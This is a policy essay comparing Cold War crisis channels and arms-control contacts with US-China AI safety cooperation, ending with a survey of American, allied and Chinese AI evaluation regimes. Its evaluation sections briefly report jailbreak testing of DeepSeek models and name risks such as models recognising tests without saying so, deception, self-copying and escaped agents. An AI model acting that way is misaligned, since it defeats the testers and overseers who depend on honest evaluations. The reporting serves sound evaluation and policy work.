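None of these channels helped when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On 28 April a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish power station about 1,100 km away. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor. When Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow, Soviet officials said they knew of no accident. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May.

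Governments then moved very fast. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, which gave its members a starting point. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, and it came into force a month later.

The convention applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed a border, or is likely to, in a way "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government concerned must then notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith", giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must follow up with what it knows about the cause, the amount and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation readings and any steps to protect people nearby. Each member names a contact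 point staffed at all hours. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is not compulsory, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

As in the 1971 agreement, the country that has the accident judges first whether it must give notice, and the convention does not define "significance". In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that reactors produce. A large group of European scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most probably to the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source and notified nobody. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it owed no notice even if the scientists were right.

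Governments also had no common way to tell the public how bad an accident was. In 1990 the IAEA and the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated 7. The country concerned does the rating, often before it knows much, so the scale is better for explaining an event than for deciding whether to warn neighbouring countries. Japan first put the March 2011 accident at Fukushima at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 only after a month.

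In May 1989 the companies and ministries that ran reactors in both blocs met in Moscow and founded their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Engineers from Soviet-built and Western plants exchanged visits. From the early 1990s the association also ran peer reviews, in which a team from other operators watches a plant at work for two or three weeks and reports its criticisms to the managers in confidence. Confidentiality made it easier to let in a foreign team, much as it helped the two navies, but it also prevented outsiders from checking whether members, including the company that ran Fukushima, had fixed the problems at their plants.

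### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China set up a direct line between their leaders in 1998, and President Clinton used it that May to discuss India's nuclear tests with President Jiang Zemin. The following year, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government called the bombing a mistake, and Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call for about a week.

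The US and Chinese defence ministries had also signed a maritime safety agreement in January 1998. Like the 1972 naval agreement, it provided for annual meetings, but it left out the signals and had no detailed rules of behaviour. In Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, one analyst dismissed it as an agreement "to talk about talking". On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 110 km from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but he could not get anyone to speak to him for about 12 hours. China held the crew for 11 days.

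The American and Chinese defence ministries added a telephone link in 2008. In 2014 and 2015 they added rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and a procedure for using the link in a crisis. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was spying, and Beijing said it was a weather airship blown off course. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart that day, and Beijing refused. If the balloon really had been blown off course, Beijing could also have warned Washington before it arrived.

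China's defence ministry said that the United States had acted irresponsibly and had not created the right atmosphere for a call. This reflects a broader objection to American ships and aircraft patrolling close to China's coast. Chinese officials regard the patrols themselves as the danger, and have compared crisis lines to seat belts that make a speeding driver feel safe enough to continue. In a 2023 paper quoted by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, China insisted on "the precedence of crisis prevention over crisis control".

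The seat-belt argument deserves more serious consideration than American officials usually give it. The 1972 agreement let both navies keep watching each other at close range, and it worked partly because the Soviet Union, which also had a large ocean-going fleet, wanted that freedom too. China disputes foreign navies' right to spy in the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, so it would concede much of its position by signing a similar agreement. But if Lehman was right that incidents fell, the Soviet record does not suggest that rules made captains more reckless. The argument also does little to explain why Jiang would refuse an apology.

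American explanations focus on how China makes decisions. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that an accord between defence ministries does not bind the rest of the Chinese government, which has repeatedly ordered the ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan. In August 2022, for example, Beijing cancelled the maritime safety meetings after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited the island. The Institute's commentary also quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who believed that Chinese crews had orders to behave aggressively. If so, their commanders would have little use for a channel meant to prevent misunderstandings. Gottemoeller and Zhukov add that the Chinese government is not used to routine messages without oversight from senior leaders.

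Some calls did get through. In October 2020 and January 2021 the top US general, Mark Milley, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to tell him that no American attack was coming, because US intelligence suggested that Beijing feared one. The calls stayed out of the news until September 2021, and Li did not have to accept an American account of an incident in which a Chinese citizen had died or a Chinese aircraft had come down. In November 2023 Xi Jinping agreed to restore military contacts. The maritime safety meetings resumed in April 2024 and took place again in 2025.

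### The case for dull traffic

Routine traffic was the feature most consistently associated with a channel's use in a crisis. The Moscow links carried a message every hour or two, so a duty officer who received an unusual one already knew that the machine worked and that the sender was genuine. The American–Chinese defence link carried occasional calls between senior people, and one person had to request each call and another had to approve it. Requesting a call in a crisis was therefore a political act, and refusing one was an easy way to show anger.

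Standing staff helped for a similar reason, provided they knew where to send a message. In 1995, the Norwegian scientists reached the wrong Russian official. Regular review seems to have mattered less, since Beijing could cancel the annual meetings held under the American–Chinese maritime agreement. The American and Soviet navies kept up their reviews because both sides had cases they wanted to raise.

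Rules requiring one government to notify another worked when their triggers left little to judgment. A missile launch is easy to identify, and the other side will probably see it anyway. Whether an event creates "a risk of nuclear war" or has "radiological safety significance" is a matter of opinion, and the government that has to decide is the one with a reason to hide the event.

The traffic may have been only a symptom of governments' willingness to talk, which also led them to answer in emergencies. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine offers a partial test, because relations collapsed while the link stayed in place. During 2022 the American centre sent Moscow 1,182 notices under New START and received 891, roughly the usual numbers. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty to put pressure on Washington over its support for Ukraine, and stopped sending notices under it. Both countries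 still promised to keep announcing missile launches under a 1988 agreement, and their operators kept testing the line several times a day.

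## Did shared standards reduce danger, and does the comparison hold for AI?

Washington and Moscow kept their line working after 2022 while relations collapsed, which shows that a channel can outlast good relations, but not that it made anyone safer. Arguments for AI cooperation that cite the Cold War usually also need to show that technical contact made the rivals more restrained. That is hard to test because the worst danger, a nuclear war, never happened. Researchers have had to look for smaller effects, such as a government giving up a weapon it could have built.

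### How experts may have changed minds

The political scientist Emanuel Adler made one of the best-known cases for expert influence in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), a study of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited both superpowers' defences against missiles. He credits an American "epistemic community", meaning a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should follow. Some members thought weapons caused international tension and others blamed conflicting interests, but Adler found that both groups wanted arms control in the short term.

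Their argument against missile defence was counterintuitive. If one country can shoot down incoming missiles, its rival will build more of them to get through. In a crisis, the defended country may also be tempted to strike first, hoping that its defences can stop whatever the rival has left. Two American scientists raised the subject in India in January 1964 at one of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met privately. An American–Soviet study group then met for ten years from 1965. Premier Kosygin still rejected the argument when the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later.

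*Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) draws on Russian archives and interviews to trace similar influence from Khrushchev's time to Yeltsin's. In a review of the book, Abrams (2001) accepts its argument that Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing came at least partly from scientists' and doctors' groups, and not from the defence and foreign ministries. Abrams was not a neutral reviewer, since he had helped found one of the doctors' groups.

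*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three of the physicists involved, describes a visit to a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States had said that the radar broke the ABM Treaty, which allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outwards. In 1987 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov took an American group there, including three members of Congress. The visitors saw that the building could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion and that the radar's wavelength was too long to direct a missile defence. It was an early-warning radar, but the treaty did not allow one at that location. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government began to tear the radar down.

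Another idea from these meetings had a larger physical result. At a workshop in October 1991, MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that Moscow dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Under the deal that followed, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads between 1993 and 2013.

### What governments might have done anyway

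Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the ABM Treaty, several of which Adler lists. They thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, they wanted recognition as equals, and they hoped to save money. The first reason is the biggest problem for Adler's argument, because a country that expects to lose a race in missile defence has a selfish reason to ban such defences. American motives were mixed too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's creators and supporters pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side at the same time.

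The treaty also did not end the arms race. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing until about 1985. It might have grown faster without the treaty, but there is no way to test that.

Contact may also have followed better relations rather than caused them. RAND researchers saw no interest in American arms control ideas among Soviet military planners in the early 1960s, and another scholar noticed a change only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Fear caused by the crisis could explain that change as well as any conference could. Better relations less easily explain contact in the 1980s, because von Hippel and his colleagues began their exchanges when tension was at its highest since 1962, and the superpowers' navies had kept up their yearly reviews even when tension was at its worst.

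A subtler objection is that governments mostly sign agreements that require little of them, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that states chose easy treaties. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at orchestra concerts. She finds no more mistakes in schools that have cut rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

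They measure the "depth" of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement usually makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a heavier threat behind it. In a simple version, suppose a state gains $G$ by cheating once and then loses $L$ in each of the next $n$ periods while its partner retaliates. Cheating does not pay if

$$G \le L(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^n)$$

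where $\delta$ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. Downs and his colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.95 and imagined two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. Two periods of retaliation were enough to protect a treaty that cut tariffs by 5%. Even endless retaliation could not protect a cut of more than about 37%.

By this measure the shared temperature scale was very shallow, so its survival is little evidence that rivals would keep a promise that harmed their interests. Relying on participants' accounts weakens the evidence further. Von Hippel and his colleagues say they wrote theirs to encourage younger physicists, and participants in contacts that led nowhere have less reason to write.

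Each side also used contact to learn about the other's weapons. In July 1989 the Soviet navy lent a cruiser to a joint experiment, in which a Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from a nuclear warhead 70 metres away. Soviet physicists later revealed that the same system had flown over American nuclear-armed ships. The Soviets had built the detector themselves, so this does not show that cooperation gave them the means to spy, but it does show how close cooperation is to spying. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this closeness is the main obstacle to arms control, because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to threaten a state's security.

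### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

If contact caused restraint, officials' papers should show them changing a position after hearing a particular argument from the other side. The evidence would be stronger if they changed it before relations improved and if doing so harmed their own interests. Evangelista's archival work is the right kind of evidence. A historian would also need a list of all the expert contacts, including forgotten ones, and pairs of similar disputes, one with contact and one without.

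One rough comparison comes from 1986, when American and Soviet scientists offered both governments the same seismic evidence on whether a test ban could be checked. Gorbachev, whom Velikhov advised closely, continued his testing moratorium until the end of the year. The US House of Representatives voted that August for a matching limit, but supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate. The experts and instruments were the same, so the responses differed because some politicians were more willing to listen than others.

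The evidence from the 1990s is similar. Relations were far better by then, and experts on both sides supported a range of joint nuclear programmes, but *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* reports that many of these programmes faltered. In Europe, the two alliances had agreed to announce and observe military exercises. The Stimson Center (1998) treated this agreement as a success, but Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, found little sign that it made either side trust the other's intentions. Negotiators had competed over the terms, which left gaps in what each side had to show.

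The broad claim that contact made the superpowers restrained has only modest support. The evidence is much better that contact corrected particular mistakes, as at Krasnoyarsk, and gave leaders a worked-out proposal when they wanted one, as with the uranium deal. The strongest objection is that states sign easy agreements, and historians of the successes rarely answer it.

### Lonergan's case for modest measures

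Lonergan uses the Cold War record to support only a modest claim. She judges the planned AI talks and incident channel only as confidence-building measures, because they would leave both countries free to develop AI, would not change the balance of power between them, and come with no enforcement or verification.

In her account, both governments face a trade-off because AI is central to their rivalry, but they also share some fears about it, especially about its role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of those decisions. China also worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. She thinks Cold War history can help somewhat in judging the prospects, though both AI and the present rivalry bring new difficulties and opportunities.

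Her modesty fits the argument about depth. Measures that require so little can survive without enforcement, but for the same reason nobody should expect too much from them. How well the comparison holds depends on how AI differs from the older technologies.

### Where AI differs

Shared evaluation is harder for AI because companies own the most capable models and employ many of the people who know how to test them, whereas governments owned the bombs and the standard kilograms. A government cannot easily offer a rival access to something it does not own, and each company also has competitors at home to worry about. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the developers the foremost experts on their own products and wants Washington to work closely with them, while keeping their commercial interests in mind. Some developers have published little to compare. A column in Jewish World Review cites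 a Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. Wyeth, a private company, is a fair counterexample because it opened its vaccine laboratories to Soviet experts, although Britain's Lister Institute refused to do the same.

The speed of change also makes agreement harder. The 1968 temperature scale lasted 22 years, while a test of AI skills can become too easy within months. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, warns that an agreement limited to today's common ground could become obsolete. Hughes found the same weakness in the European measures, which did not keep up with new military technology. The natural response is to agree on how to revise a test as well as on its contents. Metrologists did something similar when they replaced the metre bar without breaking up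 the Metre Convention, but they had years to debate the change.

The lack of a physical quantity behind AI scores is a bigger problem for deciding what a score means than for getting testers to agree. "Skill at cyberattacks" has no value apart from some set of tasks, unlike a temperature, which is real even if two thermometers both get it wrong. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that computing power is at least physical, since data centres and their power supplies are visible. But it measures what went into a model, not how dangerous the model is. The smallpox vaccine is the best precedent for agreement without a physical quantity. Its measured strength varied with the eggs used, but laboratories could compare results once WHO had fixed the procedure. Deciding what a score means is harder for AI because testers have few real disasters to check their scores against, whereas doctors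 could see whether vaccinated people caught smallpox.

The ease of copying AI models both helps and hinders shared evaluation. Two institutes can download identical copies of an open-weight model, whereas metrologists could not make identical copies of a kilogram. But the owner of a closed model will refuse to share a copy, because that would mean handing over the product. Easy copying also gives the US and Chinese governments a common worry. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* adds that criminals can choose whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions, so one country's safeguards are less effective without the other's. This is arguably a stronger shared interest than the superpowers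 had in most of their measurements.

The United States trades far more with China than it did with the Soviet Union, so both sides have more to lose from a rupture. Their AI researchers also spent years attending the same conferences, according to China-US Focus. But trade also gives the two governments more to bargain over. When officials met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says that past talks turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told China Daily (2026) that the two sides are increasingly looking for ways to stop friction in one area from spreading. On balance, trade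 makes the problem different but probably no harder, since European governments also split over colour television for commercial reasons.

China's absence from most Cold War arrangements matters more for warnings than for measurement. Chinese laboratories have been able to join the Metre Convention's comparisons since 1977, but Chinese officers don't have the decades of practice that Soviet officers had in exchanging notices with Washington. In a crisis simulation that Swaine helped run, the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat (*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, 2026). Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, point to the two countries' maritime safety meetings as proof that they can nonetheless sustain narrow, regular talks. The proof is only partial, because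 Beijing cancelled those meetings in 2022. There is now also a small expert community of the kind Adler described. American and Chinese security experts, whose dialogue helps inform official talks, want both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with nuclear command networks (AsiaOne, 2026).

### When the leader would rather not warn

Daley's main objection would hold even without these differences. He calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic" because AI negotiators can learn inspection methods from arms control but can't get a reason to agree from it. He considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. Both would gain from such warnings if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. But a large enough lead in AI might give its owner a permanent advantage, and the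 leader would then lose by declaring its runs. Some nuclear agreements relied on each side's ability to destroy the other, and an AI race might offer nothing comparable.

He also expects better inspection tools to create new problems, because AI that helps inspectors spot cheating would also help them work out secrets. If a government hides more in response, it leaves more doubt, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand further access. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a full test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept and that neither came from a seismologist.

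*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues more broadly that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order. The same reasoning would have ruled out arms control with the Soviet Union, which also opposed that order, yet the Soviet navy kept up the incident reviews.

Daley's objection is harder to answer, but it applies much less to shared tests than to declared training runs. *MAD problem* describes an option in which both countries agree on how to test models but each keeps its results private, so the leader would reveal little about its lead. Incident warnings fall in between, since a warning about an escaped agent may reveal what the agent can do.

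Much then depends on whether the leading country believes its lead will last. UK AISI found a gap of a few months between open and closed models, which does not look like a monopoly, although companies may hold stronger unreleased models. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests he thinks AI can be won, but his officials proposed the incident channel to Beijing in the same month.

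## How far apart are American, allied and Chinese AI evaluations today?

American and Chinese testers already evaluate each other's models and look for many of the same dangers. But they work separately, and their governments differ on which tests a model should have to pass.

### Ten members

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their new AI safety institutes, and the resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement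 and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a stronger focus on the science of measurement.

The network is much looser than the BIPM. Shortly before its first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described it in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to admit the Chinese government. As a compromise, they suggested inviting Chinese university centres, research organisations or prominent individuals as associates or observers. By July 2026 the members were still the original ten.

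There is a reasonable case for leaving China out. Adan and colleagues point out that institutes may not want to share elicitation techniques, because rivals could use them to build more powerful systems. They thought some methods for testing national security risks might have to stay among countries that already share intelligence, which would exclude several of the network's members. The American government gives a more political reason for taking part in the network. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI's work in the network aims partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

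The members finished their guide to automated evaluation in July 2026 and wrote it mainly for independent testers. It covers the whole process, from deciding what to measure to keeping the logs. If a tester keeps adjusting a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions, the prompt may suit only those questions. The guide therefore suggests, as one of its stricter rules, making adjustments on about 70 to 80% of the test items and reporting a score only on the rest, which the tester should not look at beforehand.

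The guide leaves out most of the tests that bear directly on serious danger. It does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, trials of how much a model helps a human, or tests of how a model tends to behave when left to itself, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 would fall outside its scope because the model had to carry out attacks as an agent.

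The members also have not settled whether a smaller, cheaper version of a test is good practice, or how to detect a model that recognises a test without saying so. Some have published their own suggestions. France's institute, for example, advises testers with little money to ask first which results would change a decision. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the next guides will focus particularly on agents.

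It took friendly governments 20 months to agree in writing on the simplest kind of test. But the guide is public, so a Chinese laboratory could already follow it without joining any group.

### CAISI and the Chinese models

CAISI has a more political job than the metrologists at NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, whose thermometers helped to define the temperature scale of 1968. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told it to help industry develop voluntary standards. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, publish the results and look for "malign foreign influence".

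NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gave the first results in September 2025, comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak prompt to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

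CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In December 2025 it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

China's foreign ministry had already given a general answer to such findings in early 2025, when several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices. It accused them of overstretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology.

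CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the most detailed of the later reports, shows how much the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of very hard science questions, it scored 91.4%, while three leading American models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, while the American models scored between 60.7% and 80.1%.

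Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of two recent American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On CAISI's software test, however, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. The model's training data may have included questions from public tests, or rewriting software may be a different skill from the ones Z.ai measured. Z.ai cannot easily find out which explanation is right because CAISI keeps its test private.

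But the report also shows a small, unplanned agreement between the blocs. Before relying on its own setup, CAISI reran two of the public benchmarks that Z.ai had reported and got matching results. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings and its custom prompt for mathematics, without which GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower.

Results from allied institutes mostly agree. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of an American model released four months earlier, which is consistent with UK AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month gap for leading open-weight models. Japan's institute has also begun publishing tests of Chinese models. In October 2026 it reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026) ("The Chinese open AI GLM-5.3").

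Scores for the same model still vary slightly between reports. In its own report, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. In the Kimi K3 assessment, published six days later, UK AISI and CAISI scored it at 24%. The difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance and more likely reflects a change in settings. It is still small compared with the 57.2% that the strongest American model scored.

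### The publishing halt

CAISI's position in Washington weakened considerably in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page section about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

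Members of both parties objected to the halt in CAISI's reports. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt and the departures of Burns and his successor, Chris Falls. Khanna (2026) cites reports that the White House had ousted both men, whereas ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says that Burns's replacement resigned.

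By November 2026 CAISI still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring CAISI more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), uses the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

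The same story says that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, but some work has still come out. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed the next week. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring uplift, which is open for comment until February 2027. All the model assessments NIST lists from CAISI's time under its present mandate are of Chinese models, with American models used for comparison. A Chinese official could fairly ask why Washington publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones. Khanna, by contrast, complained that CAISI was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. The GLM-5.2 report, unlike the 2025 evaluations, has no section on party narratives.

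The executive order of 2 June also called for a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced American models, which the White House finished by early August. The tests cover only cyberattack skills (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). In September, CBS News reported that the government had not released the text (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Until it does, institutes outside the process, including allied ones, cannot check whether their own tests match.

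### China's pass marks

China's general statement on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published it in September 2024, and a second version followed a year later. The second version divides risks into flaws in the technology itself, dangers in how people use it, and wider effects on society. The dangers it names include loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also proposes five levels of risk, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, but it provides no test for assigning a particular model to a level.

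TC260 published its numbers in a separate document, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Chinese regulators expect companies to do this kind of assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public.

Under the 2024 text, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, stolen trade secrets and unreliable medical advice. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

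A sample of 1,000 gives a fairly precise result. A model whose answers are acceptable 89% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-six chance of passing by luck. The larger problem is that each company writes its own questions, so a 95% score from one company and a 92% score from another are weak evidence of which chatbot is safer.

The American and Chinese governments' tests also treat political content in opposite ways. CAISI marks a model down for repeating the Chinese Communist Party's account of a sensitive subject, while the Chinese standard treats contradicting that account as a fault. The two sides could agree exactly on how often a model follows the party line and still judge the same answers in opposite ways. More accurate measurement would not remove that disagreement, so a shared evaluation would do better to leave political content out.

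### Chinese tests for extreme risks

China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched in Paris in February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit. It is a coalition that includes Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association represents Chinese AI safety work abroad, while its members do the testing in their own laboratories. A foreign institute wanting to compare results would therefore have to find the right laboratory as well as the association.

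Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for extreme risks in July 2025. It borrows general risk-management steps from international and Chinese standards and adds two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, after which a developer should add safeguards and limit deployment. A "red line" marks a danger the framework treats as intolerable, and a developer whose model crosses it should stop.

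The laboratory published its first results, which covered both Chinese and American models, the same month. It found that no model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none had crossed it for cyberattacks or for AI research that escapes human control. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. The models tested were far weaker than today's, and the 2026 edition by Liu and colleagues uses harder tests.

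Concordia AI's monitoring platform, launched in November 2025, tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It combines benchmarks of what a model can do with benchmarks of how well it refuses harmful requests and behaves safely into a single index. Higher scores mean more risk, so a very capable model with weak safeguards scores worst. The platform's first report found that the highest scores had risen over the previous year. The index is useful for tracking trends, but a rise in a model's score may not show whether the model became more capable or less cautious.

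Chinese developers have also begun to act on their own tests. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That is a short delay, given that an open release cannot be reversed. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports.

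Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives details that another tester needs, including the maximum length of the model's answers and the randomness setting. The company used an American model, GPT-5.6-luna, to mark the answers to one difficult exam.

### Side by side

The table also includes the European Union, because its rules are the most developed on the allied side. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies should assess severe risks. Companies sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

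| | Risk categories | Test methods | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States and allies** | | | |
| CAISI | Cyberattacks, hijacked agents, weak safeguards; in 2025 also party narratives | Public and private benchmarks; runs open-weight models on its own servers | None in its published assessments, which compare models with American ones |
| UK AISI (cyber tests) | Cyberattacks | Short tasks at four levels of difficulty; simulated networks | None in its published comparison, which estimates months behind the frontier |
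| EU code of practice | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Companies test their own models, by methods that others can reproduce | Each company defines its own risk levels |
| **China** | | | |
| TC260 requirements (2024) | 31 risks, mostly concerning content | Company's own bank of at least 2,000 questions | 90% acceptable answers; at least 95% correct refusals; at most 5% wrong refusals |
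| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, manipulation, deception, self-copying, uncontrolled AI research | Benchmarks; agents in sealed-off computers; simulated conversations | Yellow and red lines |
| Concordia AI | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, loss of control | Benchmarks for capability and for safety | None; ranks models by an index |

American, allied and Chinese lists of AI dangers are more alike than the politics would suggest. A European company would probably find the Shanghai framework more familiar than the American government's August tests, which cover only cyberattacks. Testers of dangerous abilities also use fairly similar methods, and some already use the same benchmarks, such as Cybench.

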